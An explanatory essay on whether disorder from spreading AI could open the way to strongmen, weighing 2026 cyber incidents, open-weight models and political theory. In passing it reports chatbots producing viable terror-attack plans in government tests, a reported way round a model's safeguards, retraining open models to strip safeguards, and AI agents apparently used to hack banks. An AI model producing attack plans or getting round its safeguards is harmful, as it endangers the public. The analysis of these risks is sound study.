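# Could disorder caused by the spread of AI open the way to strongmen?

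## The argument that disorder from AI could produce strongmen

AI diffusion is the spread of capable artificial intelligence (AI) to many people and groups through cheap services or freely downloadable models. Many researchers and companies favour it as a safeguard against concentrated power. They argue that if most people have capable AI, a single person, company or government will find it harder to use AI to dominate the rest. The objection is that diffusion could produce the concentrated power it is meant to prevent. It may bring cyberattacks, fraud, terrorism and a flood of fabricated news, and people tired of these may accept whoever promises to end them.

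*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five routes by which AI capability spreads: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters (the numbers that training produces), and nobody can take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how people can retrain these models to get round the built-in safeguards. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Amazon, Google and OpenAI, companies that favour open weights acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". A government that comes to regret AI diffusion therefore has no simple way to reverse it.

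### Why people propose wide access

The worry behind the proposal concerns frontier AI developers, the companies or state projects that hold the most capable AI systems. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration*. A ruler who needs that many people has to keep them at least roughly content. AI systems that do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers could remove the need for so many people.

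They could also make lock-in possible, in which one set of rulers or values becomes extremely hard to displace. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could go on applying a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A single world power would have no foreign rival to bring it down.

Wide access to AI is supposed to stop the process early by denying anyone a large lead. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against licensing AI development on the grounds that full access to a powerful model gives people far more power than access through a restricted service. He argued that licensing would therefore give a few companies an enormous advantage and attract people who crave power to jobs inside them. An analysis from Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further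 and treats decentralised access as the only remedy for concentrated power. The computer scientist Boaz Barak likewise writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence" in *All Watched Over* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory.

The objection has advocates too, and some of them also favour diffusion. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) expects a "Let It Rip" policy to end in chaos and a "Lock It Down" policy to end in dystopia, and he presents the lock-down as people's response to the chaos. Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the havoc bad actors could cause gives governments reasons to centralise, and that catastrophes have historically opened the way to power grabs. They still want AI to spread, together with heavy investment in defences, because they regard centralisation as the most likely route to the outcome they fear. These writers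 mostly have in mind control over AI itself passing into a few hands, and it would take further argument to show that this would lead to a strongman ruling a country.

### The five links

Call anyone who uses disorder to gather power and remove checks on it a consolidator. The argument then runs:

1. AI diffusion causes serious disorder.
2. The disorder makes people want order at the price of freedom.
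3. Some actor has the means to supply that order.
4. That actor removes the checks on its power.
5. The new power lasts.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly break AI catastrophes into steps and insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same applies here: a vivid demonstration of AI hacking is relevant to whether the spread of AI causes disorder, but not to whether frightened voters prefer autocrats.

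**Diffusion causes serious disorder.** This would look doubtful if capable models kept spreading while deaths, outages and fraud losses stayed flat, or if the damage rose just as fast where access was narrow. Much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. The signatories of the Microsoft letter hold that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights that the opposite is at least as likely, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defence against it would take years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), point to software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone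 can download it, yet it became mainly a tool of defence. They acknowledge that the early internet was disorderly, with fifteen-year-olds able to knock leading shopping sites offline. That disorder came from a widely shared technology and did not produce a strongman.

**People will give up freedom for order.** Thomas Hobbes gave this idea its classic form in the seventeenth century. It would be wrong if people responded to attacks by helping one another, voting out leaders who had failed to protect them, or demanding better policing without giving up their liberties. Howard cites sociologists' work on "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. He also quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit on the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which in her account turned the public against one-party rule and revived civil society. The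 earthquake is a good counterexample to the claim that disaster always favours authority. It is weaker evidence about terrorism or sabotage, which have perpetrators who may be planning another attack.

**Someone can supply the order.** They might do so through armed force, money, a disciplined organisation or the technical ability to stop the attacks. It would count against this step if disorder dragged on because nobody was strong enough to end it, or if ordinary institutions dealt with it and nobody gained much power. Kapoor and Narayanan hope for the second outcome through resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to strengthen their own defences, but admit that this takes competent government. In the United States, where they think procedure and veto points have made it hard for the state to act,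 unilateral action by the executive starts to look like the only thing that works. On that view, weak government institutions make it easier for someone to consolidate power.

**The supplier of order removes checks on its power.** A government can restore order and leave courts, elections and the press alone. One sign that checks still work is that legislatures narrow emergency measures or judges strike them down. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

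The spread of AI makes disorder more likely, but it may also make a strongman less likely to consolidate power, which critics of that spread tend to overlook. If AI is widespread enough to cause serious disorder, the strongman's opponents have it too. Open weights cannot be recalled, so disarming those opponents would mean policing the machines that run the models. Howard quotes the policy researcher Yo Shavit, who concluded that exhaustive enforcement through chips would require surveillance of citizens' personal computers. A strongman would therefore have to either build a very intrusive state or tolerate well-equipped opponents, perhaps relying on having better models and more computing power than they do.

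**The new power lasts.** Expired powers, reversals in court and rulers who fall within a few years would be evidence against this. Drago and Laine cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that government powers grow in a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards. The American record that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is mixed. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. Dynamite terrorism, however, led to an expansion of federal surveillance that the country accepted. Neither episode came near dictatorship. Lock-in would also require more than a lasting law, since most people would have to want the rulers gone and be unable to remove them.

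### What happens when the links are multiplied

Suppose that each link has a 60% chance of holding, given that all the links before it have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

These figures are invented and are not estimates. They show how someone can find every step more likely than not and still have good reason to think the conclusion unlikely. They also show that evidence is most useful when it reveals a weak link. If research showed that one of the five links was certain, the total would rise only to 13%. If research cut one link to 10%, the total would fall to about 1.3%, and no amount of evidence for the other links could raise it above 10%.

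The result depends heavily on the condition "given that all the links before it have held." If half of all countries had fragile institutions, where each step happens 90% of the time, and half had sturdy ones, where each step happens 30% of the time, every step would still happen 60% of the time on average. But the full chain would be completed in about 30% of countries, nearly four times the share found by multiplying the five averages, because the failures cluster in the same places. Multiplying the averages would therefore badly understate the danger and hide the fact that almost all of it lies in the fragile half.

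The links can also reinforce one another. A crackdown may drive opponents to violence, which frightens more people into supporting the crackdown. Crises also recur, and if each of ten independent crises had an 8% chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 55%.

Even a reliable figure would not settle whether to spread AI, because the risk of lock-in with wide access has to be compared with the risk without it. Restricting AI is also dangerous. 80,000 Hours describes ways that power could become extremely concentrated without public disorder. For example, people who control military AI systems could stage a coup, or one developer could get so far ahead in AI research that rivals never catch up.

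### Real, perceived and staged disorder

The argument involves three kinds of disorder that are easy to confuse. Real disorder consists of events such as deaths, hospital outages and the theft of savings. Perceived disorder is what people believe about such events, and it can be much larger or smaller than the real disorder. Staged disorder occurs when a leader invents a threat, or exaggerates a real one until it serves the same purpose.

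The argument assumes that the spread of AI causes real disorder, but people give up freedoms in response to the disorder they perceive. If perception alone is enough, a would-be strongman may not need AI to spread, and restricting AI would reduce the danger less than it seems. Drago and Laine mention the political scientist Ole Wæver, who held that merely framing something as a security issue can help to justify extraordinary measures. An exaggerated threat is also hard to expose when part of it is real. Barak notes that there were many real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. He thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case.

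Expected harm can shift power before much harm has occurred. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit undiscovered software flaws, and gave it only to a fixed group of critical-infrastructure companies so that they could repair their systems. On June 2 the Trump administration ordered a new clearinghouse, through which the federal government would spend up to 30 days checking certain frontier models before their developers released them. Ten days later, after Amazon had reported a way round the safeguards of Fable, the public version of Mythos, the White House barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them entirely. A demonstrated capability and fear of what it might do drove these steps, but the order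 also followed a public quarrel between the government and Anthropic over military use of its models, which left outsiders unsure how far safety was the motive. The episode is weak evidence for the full argument, because control over AI moved towards a few companies and agencies only for a time, no court or election lost its power, and by November Anthropic had publicly released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

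Real harm may have little political effect. Drago and Laine expect no policy change from a small AI failure that looks like a glitch, and only modest changes to liability or criminal law from limited misuse. They expect a dramatic turn towards centralisation after a mass-casualty attack, whether a person carried it out with AI or an AI system acted on its own. For an attack by a person to have this effect, the public would have to know that AI was involved, and that might stay unclear for years after an engineered pandemic. No event has yet tested these predictions.

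### Strongmen, parties and companies

The classic strongman is a single leader whose power is personal. Such a leader can act fast and represent the promise of order, but depends on the loyalty of soldiers and officials and eventually dies. Durability, the last link in the argument, has therefore traditionally been weakest under personal rule, and loyal AI systems might change this form of rule the most.

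A ruling party can survive the death of its leader because it has members, offices and at least a rough procedure for choosing the next one. It may also take power with a promise to give it up. Drago and Laine recall that in Marxist-Leninist theory the dictatorship of the proletariat was to be temporary and the state was to wither away, but in practice the concentrated power passed to Stalin. Rule by a party can therefore also be rule by a strongman, who may gain power by capturing the party's organization.

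A frontier AI developer could also take the strongman's role. It might be better able than any police force to stop AI-enabled attacks, but it has no army and no lawful authority to govern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that companies, such as the East India Company, have nonetheless captured states or taken on some of their functions. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely hold powerful AI without checks on both.

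Government officials and company executives might also consolidate power together. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which fear of China leads the United States to place all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and over several years its executives come to steer the council's decisions. This could happen while elections continue, and the public might have no single ruler to blame.

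## How the spread of AI can weaken states and enable attacks

One way the spread of AI could cause serious disorder is by leaving the state too weak to do its job. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow the term "absent Leviathan" for a state that cannot provide basic services, keep order or protect rights. They argue that if artificial general intelligence spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments, the state loses capacity and legitimacy relative to everyone else. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Their argument depends on the difference in speed, because a government that adopted such AI as fast as its citizens and criminals would not obviously lose anything.

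The state could fall behind because attacks become cheaper, because AI-generated paperwork overwhelms its agencies and courts, or because people start buying from companies what they used to get from the government.

### Cheaper attacks

A cyberattack requires someone to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, look for organisations that have not fixed it, break in, and take or damage something of value. The skill this requires has limited the number of serious attackers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work. After a series of bank break-ins in autumn 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

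AI can therefore increase both the number of people able to attack and the number of times each of them tries. It can also help defenders. A simple model keeps these effects apart:

successful attacks = capable actors × attempts per actor × success rate

Suppose that 1,000 people can mount some kind of attack, each tries once a year, and 1% of attempts succeed, so there are 10 successful attacks a year. If AI lets 100,000 people try, while better defences cut the success rate to 0.05%, there are 50. Successful attacks rise fivefold even though the success rate falls twentyfold, because there are a hundred times as many attackers. To hold the total at 10, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.01%. If AI agents also let each attacker try ten times a year, the 50 successful attacks become 500.

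These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Most people with access to a capable model don't want to rob a bank. Newcomers who rely on AI will probably be clumsier than the original thousand, so the success rate could fall even if defences don't improve. A single fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, however many attackers there are. The model also counts every success equally, but fifty stolen customer lists do less harm than one poisoned water supply, so an estimate of disorder needs a fourth term for the harm each success causes.

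The South Korean break-ins fit the worrying version of the model fairly well. They came to light on 30 September, and within a week officials knew of at least seven institutions and 68,000 people affected. They suspected that the attackers had used a Chinese cybersecurity tool called Artex AI. By 14 October regulators had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Two weeks later the count had reached at least 20 firms (Jun, 2026, *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*). The brokerage Daishin Securities had to review more than 60,000 signals disguised as legitimate service requests before it could confirm that it had lost the data of 38,490 customers. On 21 October regulators detected over 4.4 million scans, in which a program checks a financial system for a way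 in.

Nobody has established who the attackers were. Most of the scans came from North Korean internet addresses, but South Korea's Financial Security Institute pointed out that attackers can fake an address or route traffic through another country. Officials suspect that AI agents played a role but have not confirmed it. The break-ins also do not show how attackers would fare against good defences, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October. The harm was modest for so many intrusions. Daishin saw no sign that anyone had misused the data or reached its core business systems.

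The success rate depends partly on how many openings exist and how long they stay open. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to look for flaws. Some of the increase arises because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so more flaws get one, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws.

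Recording a software flaw is partly good news, because the flaw already existed and finding it is the first step towards repair. The danger is that attackers might exploit it before it is repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable. But if the share held while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because slower attacks on flaws published in 2026 might not have happened yet when VulnCheck calculated the figure. Even so, defenders seem to have more flaws to repair and less time to repair them.

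Chatbots could also help people plan physical attacks. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, four leading chatbots produced attack plans that government testers judged viable. However, the testers tried only one scenario on each chatbot and did not check that every step would work.

### Overloaded agencies and courts

AI could also weaken a state without anyone breaking the law. Many public institutions rely, usually implicitly, on the effort it takes to use them. Someone who wants to sue a neighbour, appeal a tax bill or object to a new regulation has to spend hours on it or pay a lawyer. That effort deters frivolous claims, but also many good ones. AI can write a claim in minutes, but an official or a judge still has to read it.

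Even a moderate increase in workload can do lasting damage. A court that receives and decides 1,000 cases a month keeps up. If AI raises the number of new cases to 1,200 a month and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 200 a month. After two years it reaches 4,800 cases, nearly five months of work.

Samuel Hammond, one of the three writers on the absent Leviathan, had described this overload two years earlier in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The essay is a dated scenario that assumes the US government changes little or not at all. In 2028–31, messages from AI lobbyists and automated callers who imitate local accents flood the offices of Congress. In 2032–35, regulators suffer what amount to denial-of-service attacks, receiving so many requests that they can't function. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which start sorting disputes by type.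 The tax authority audits a sharply falling share of returns because AI accountants have made everyone's affairs more complicated.

Bullock and colleagues add that billions of AI agents acting for their users could make economic life too busy and intricate for officials to follow. Governments can regulate only activity they can measure, which the political scientist James C. Scott called "legible". Some people would hide on purpose, behind synthetic identities or elaborate financial structures, but the volume of activity alone might be more than officials could track.

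Officials can use AI too, and a court with good AI could sort claims as quickly as litigants produce them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that better AI could also help audit the complicated tax returns of rich Americans. The current automated system singles out people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. But they also cite a field evaluation in which a tax department tried a model that detected fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results, a problem that a better model would not solve.

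Software maintainers have already faced this kind of overload. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, received a wave of reports about security flaws, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, says that researchers with AI tools accounted for a large part of it. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October 2026 the project has accepted private reports only of serious flaws, and people must post the rest in public. More than 90% of the reports in recent years had fallen below the new threshold. Earlier, in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to rank flaws by factors such as whether outsiders can reach the affected system and whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and to repair the worst within three days.

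Both cases are small versions of what Hammond expects in the courts, and both institutions kept working. Courts have less room to adapt, because a judge cannot hand a minor lawsuit to the public the way the curl project can publish a minor flaw and invite strangers to help fix it. A litigant whose case waits for years has also lost something the state owed them.

### Private services in place of public ones

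When public agencies fall behind, companies can sell a substitute. In Hammond's scenario, AI judges in private arbitration take over much of civil and commercial law in 2032–35, and consumers come to trust automated product ratings more than government inspectors. In 2036–39, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks. The state ends up enforcing only a small part of its own rules and buys most of its remaining capacity from a few large companies.

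Hammond's example is the taxi industry. By his figures, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Control over the market passed from a public commission to competing companies with their own systems for rating drivers and passengers. This is good evidence that private systems can replace public regulation quickly, but not that the change destroys a state's legitimacy, since New York's government survived it without much trouble. The risk to legitimacy may be greater in security and justice. People who pay for private guards have less reason to pay taxes for police, and people who cannot afford guards get worse policing. Private providers can also exclude people more freely than a government can, and Hammond notes that they need not respect customers' rights as a government must.

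Dictatorship is one of several outcomes in the scenario, and fragmentation is at least as prominent. The United States does not end up under a single strongman. From 2040 it would be a failed state if not for a patchwork of small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing, and its army deals mostly with threats at home. Other countries become police states or monarchies, collapse, or turn into open societies with capable digital governments, and strong states conquer their failed neighbours. Hammond does see a precedent for consolidation in the printing press, which he says led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state, a process that took most of two centuries.

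By December 2026 only his first period, 2024–27, was far enough along to check, and his security predictions for it had a mixed record. He expected several AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers in a way that would remind experts of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that crippled much of the early internet in 1988. The South Korean break-ins may well have involved agents, and OpenAI has admitted to breaching an Australian government health website, but these were intrusions into particular systems, not a self-spreading infection. He also expected a rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Washington's decision in June to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models was a small, temporary step in that direction. Federal safety checks on the most capable models came earlier than the 2028–31 period by which he expected them. His dates for overloaded courts and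 retreating agencies are still years away, so nothing has yet confirmed or refuted the part of the scenario that matters most for state capacity.

He did not foresee that defenders might cause much of the early disruption themselves.

### The outages of November 2026

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes serious failures at four large American institutions within six days. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day from 12 November. On 13 November, network trouble at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, spread across 17 of its 22 en route control centres, and the government stopped departures at every airport in the country. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop. A fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase then delayed online banking at several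 large banks, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified internal network went down.

Officials denied that the outages were attacks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Several politicians and experts still suggested a connection to AI. They said that AI finds flaws faster than before, so organisations rush to install repairs, which can then break things. Microsoft alone fixed 1,474 flaws in its October round of updates and 1,094 in November's. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by Lichtenberg, says that emergency repairs now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

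This account fits some of the outages much better than others:

| Institution | Explanation on record | Connection to flaws that AI found |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The agency cited routine maintenance | Clayton said that newly identified flaws had prompted the repairs |
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a July server fix, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline | None shown; the company denied that AI tools caused the failure |
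| FAA | A site that was getting a new router flooded the network with data | None shown |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None shown |

The FAA's failure looks like an ordinary accident of replacing old equipment. No federal agency has published an account of the four November outages together. The board that reviews major cyber incidents has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything". It is therefore plausible that AI played a part in the NSA's outage, but little more than a guess that it did in the others.

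If the account is right even in part, it complicates the case against wide access to powerful AI. AI-assisted teams at OpenAI and two security companies found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and according to one report these were the flaws the NSA was repairing. A rule limiting powerful AI to frontier developers and security firms would not have prevented those searches or the rush to repair what they found. Wide access still adds to the pressure to repair flaws quickly, because defenders hurry when they expect attackers to have similar tools.

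### Reasons to expect less harm

A single successful attack could matter most in biology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt to cause a pandemic has a one in 100,000 chance of working. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1%. With 100,000 attempts, it is about 63%. The risk therefore depends on whether AI makes large numbers of untrained people capable of such attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks.

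That is direct evidence, and better than testing a chatbot on exam questions, because laboratory work involves practical skill that written advice may not supply. But a trial of this size can miss a small effect. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, and the result provides little evidence about people who already have training.

AI can also help build defenses that attackers cannot overcome by numbers alone. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. A proof can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas an ordinary repair fixes only one. In the model above, the success rate for that class of attack falls to zero, so the number of attackers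 no longer matters. But some of the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software. Proofs also don't protect against stolen passwords or machines carelessly left open to the internet.

Sean Lawson, who has written on the rhetoric of American cybersecurity policy, doubts the forecasts of catastrophe altogether. In *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), he argues that experts have been predicting a crippling cyberattack for thirty years and have repeatedly been wrong. A 1996 exercise at the research organisation RAND simulated devastating Iranian cyberattacks on Iran's neighbours and the United States. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, and cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson thinks planning for disasters is worthwhile, but he suspects that AI companies rehearsing for one also want to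 influence Congress in their favour.

In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) also objects to the way commentators group incidents together. In October hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, and some commentators soon cited the attack in warnings about AI. Lawson points out that experts thought it more likely that the hackers had used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Grouping such cases with bank break-ins, deepfakes and the effects of AI on schools makes several problems look like one enormous threat. Similarly, a record number of software flaws, a grounded air fleet and a stolen customer list, all from 2026, are not evidence of a single trend.

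People closer to the industry are much more worried. For *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who all expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater says it is managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. As Lawson points out, some of these people sell AI or protection from it, but an investor that overestimates the danger loses money.

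The failed predictions that Lawson documents should be taken seriously, because the number of hackers and connected machines grew enormously over those thirty years without the predicted collapse. But throughout that period, a serious attack required scarce skill. South Korea is an early sign that AI might remove that limit, which would make the past a weaker guide. The record is most persuasive against the idea that many break-ins must add up to a catastrophe, since breaking into a system is much easier than keeping a country's power or water off for weeks.

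### Disruption or a failure of protection

A state fails to protect people when they can no longer expect it to stop attackers or restore what they depend on, and they start looking for somebody else who will. Examples would be weeks without electricity when the government could not say when power would return, or a run of killings that the police could not stop. The events of 2026 caused disruption, some of it expensive, but were well short of this. People lost flights, hours of work and access to their bank accounts, and many South Koreans lost control of their personal data.

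Governments also responded in ordinary ways that took no power from courts or legislatures. South Korean regulators reviewed hundreds of firms within about a week of the first reports. When they checked KB Kookmin Bank's figures in detail, the count of people affected rose from 119 to 2,210, which suggests that first reports of damage can be far too low, but also that regulators were checking them. In the United States, the president replaced the national cyber director, and members of Congress proposed new bodies to investigate failures.

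Both governments did worse at explaining what had happened. South Korea had not identified the attackers by late October, and attackers who expect to stay anonymous have little reason to stop. The United States asked each institution to account for its own failure and had no independent body to check the answers. The leaders who spoke to VandeHei and Allen expect outages in 2027 to become like weather, frequent and occasionally frightening, and expect people to learn to live with them. People may tolerate that for a long time if they believe the outages are accidents. But in November many feared an attack before officials had said anything about the cause, and officials then had little evidence to support their explanation.

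## Why people facing disorder may accept a ruler who restores order

People who can no longer rely on the state for protection might arm themselves, pay someone else to protect them or submit to a new ruler. Political theorists have offered several explanations of why so many end up with a ruler, and they disagree about whether people choose that ruler or merely fail to resist. This matters because people can withdraw their consent from a strongman who needs it, but a strongman who needs only soldiers may not care whether they consent.

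### Hobbes on fear between equals

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Nobody is therefore strong enough to feel safe. When two people want something they cannot share, each knows that the other might attack. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is to attack first, which he calls "anticipation". Peaceful people have to do this too, because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and anyone who only defends themselves will eventually face a conqueror who has grown too powerful to resist.

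Two people who both prefer peace can end up fighting. Suppose, for illustration, that striking first leaves a person 20 units worse off and being struck leaves them 100 units worse off. Each would then do better to strike first if they think the other is more than 20% likely to attack. Because both reason this way, a small suspicion on either side can grow until both pass that 20% threshold.

Most of the damage from disorder comes from the fear of attack, because people do little farming, building or trading when someone else may take what they produce. Hobbes counts as war all the time in which people have no assurance against attack, just as bad weather means days of likely rain and not a single shower.

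Hobbes argues that promises alone do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance fails because a slightly bigger one can defeat it. A large crowd fails if its members each follow their own judgement, and an army that disbands after one victory leaves people unprotected again. His solution is for everyone to agree with one another to hand their power permanently to a single sovereign who can punish whoever breaks the peace. In the example, if every attacker is sure to receive a penalty of 200, the total loss from striking first rises to 220, so striking first is never the better choice, however suspicious people are. But if the sovereign catches only one attacker in ten, the expected penalty falls to 20, and striking first becomes the better choice again once people put the chance of being attacked above 40%.

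The remedy therefore fails when the sovereign cannot find the attackers. Wide access to capable AI could let the weak do more harm, bringing people closer to the equality Hobbes described. It could also make punishment rarer if attackers remain as hard to identify as those who broke into South Korea's banks in 2026. A ruler might then offer much less safety than people expect in return for their obedience.

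Hobbes also gives a counterexample to his own theory. Independent kings have no common ruler and keep forts, guns and spies on their frontiers, yet their subjects go on working. Hobbes says this is because the kings protect their subjects' industry. Even so, the case suggests that well-armed equals can sometimes maintain a tolerable stand-off without a common ruler.

### Locke's objection to an unchecked ruler

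John Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), accepted much of this diagnosis. He thought that when people judge their own disputes, self-love makes them partial and anger makes them punish too harshly. But "absolute monarchs are but men", he wrote, so an absolute ruler also judges his own case, but he commands a multitude and nobody may question him. Locke argued that people living without a government at least have no duty to submit to an unjust neighbour.

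Locke thought that people without a government lack three things: a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out the judge's decisions. He wanted a government that provides all three and draws its force from the community. An absolute ruler reliably supplies only the power. Locke also preferred to leave lawmaking to an assembly whose members later go back to living under the laws they made, because he thought a single ruler or a permanent assembly tends to develop interests separate from everyone else's.

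An absolute ruler is worse than disorder if his abuses do more harm than the violence he prevents would have done, and neither philosopher had a way to measure that. Locke's alternative also has a weakness, because it needs someone to enforce the law during a crisis. He conceded that when the chief executive abandons that duty, the country falls into anarchy.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Locke described government as set up by agreement, and Hobbes thought it could begin that way or by conquest. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that no large society has ever obtained order by agreement. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a good share of the benefits of peace, and the others notice if it stops cooperating. In a population of a million, a typical person gets about a millionth of the benefit but bears the whole burden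 of anything they do to secure peace.

Order can come from bandits who settle down. Roving bandits take what they can and leave, so people produce little and there is little to steal. A stationary bandit is an armed ruler who holds a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce as tax. His subjects keep the rest, so they produce more, and he ends up richer than he was as a raider. He also gains from providing public goods such as roads, as long as his share of the extra output covers the cost.

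Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he suppressed bandits and defeated the large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. One warlord is weak evidence, and the armed groups that tax people in collapsed states are a better test of the idea.

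A simple example shows how both sides can gain. Suppose that taxes discourage work, so that output is 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t. The ruler then collects:

revenue = 100t(1 − t)

Revenue rises until the tax rate reaches 50% and then falls, because the loss of output outweighs the ruler's larger share. At 50%, output is 50, the ruler takes 25 and the people keep 25. If looting had left them 10, they are much better off, even though he is taking as much as he can. Now suppose that keeping order costs 5, and that a government collects only that amount:

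| | Tax rate | Output | Collected | Left to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | none | low | whatever they find | 10 |
| Stationary bandit | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Government taxing only for order | about 5.3% | 94.7 | 5 | 89.7 |

People can therefore be right to prefer the stationary bandit to looters, even if he takes most of what a restrained government would have left them.

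A democracy can do better than an autocrat even if its voters are selfish. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a selfish majority takes less than an autocrat would, because its members also earn incomes that high taxes reduce. In the example, a majority that earned a third of all income and kept all the tax revenue would do best with a tax rate of 25%. A majority that earned half or more would do best by taking nothing for itself.

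A stationary bandit's restraint depends on his expecting to stay. If a herd of cattle is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last three years would get 30 by taxing the herd and 100 by seizing it, so he seizes it. He might promise not to, but no judge can hold him to the promise. Olson concluded that a ruler with no reason to care about future output behaves like a roving bandit. Disorder makes such rulers more likely, because a ruler surrounded by armed rivals has good reason to doubt that he will still be in charge in ten years. Under this theory, restraint is therefore most likely from rulers who are already secure.

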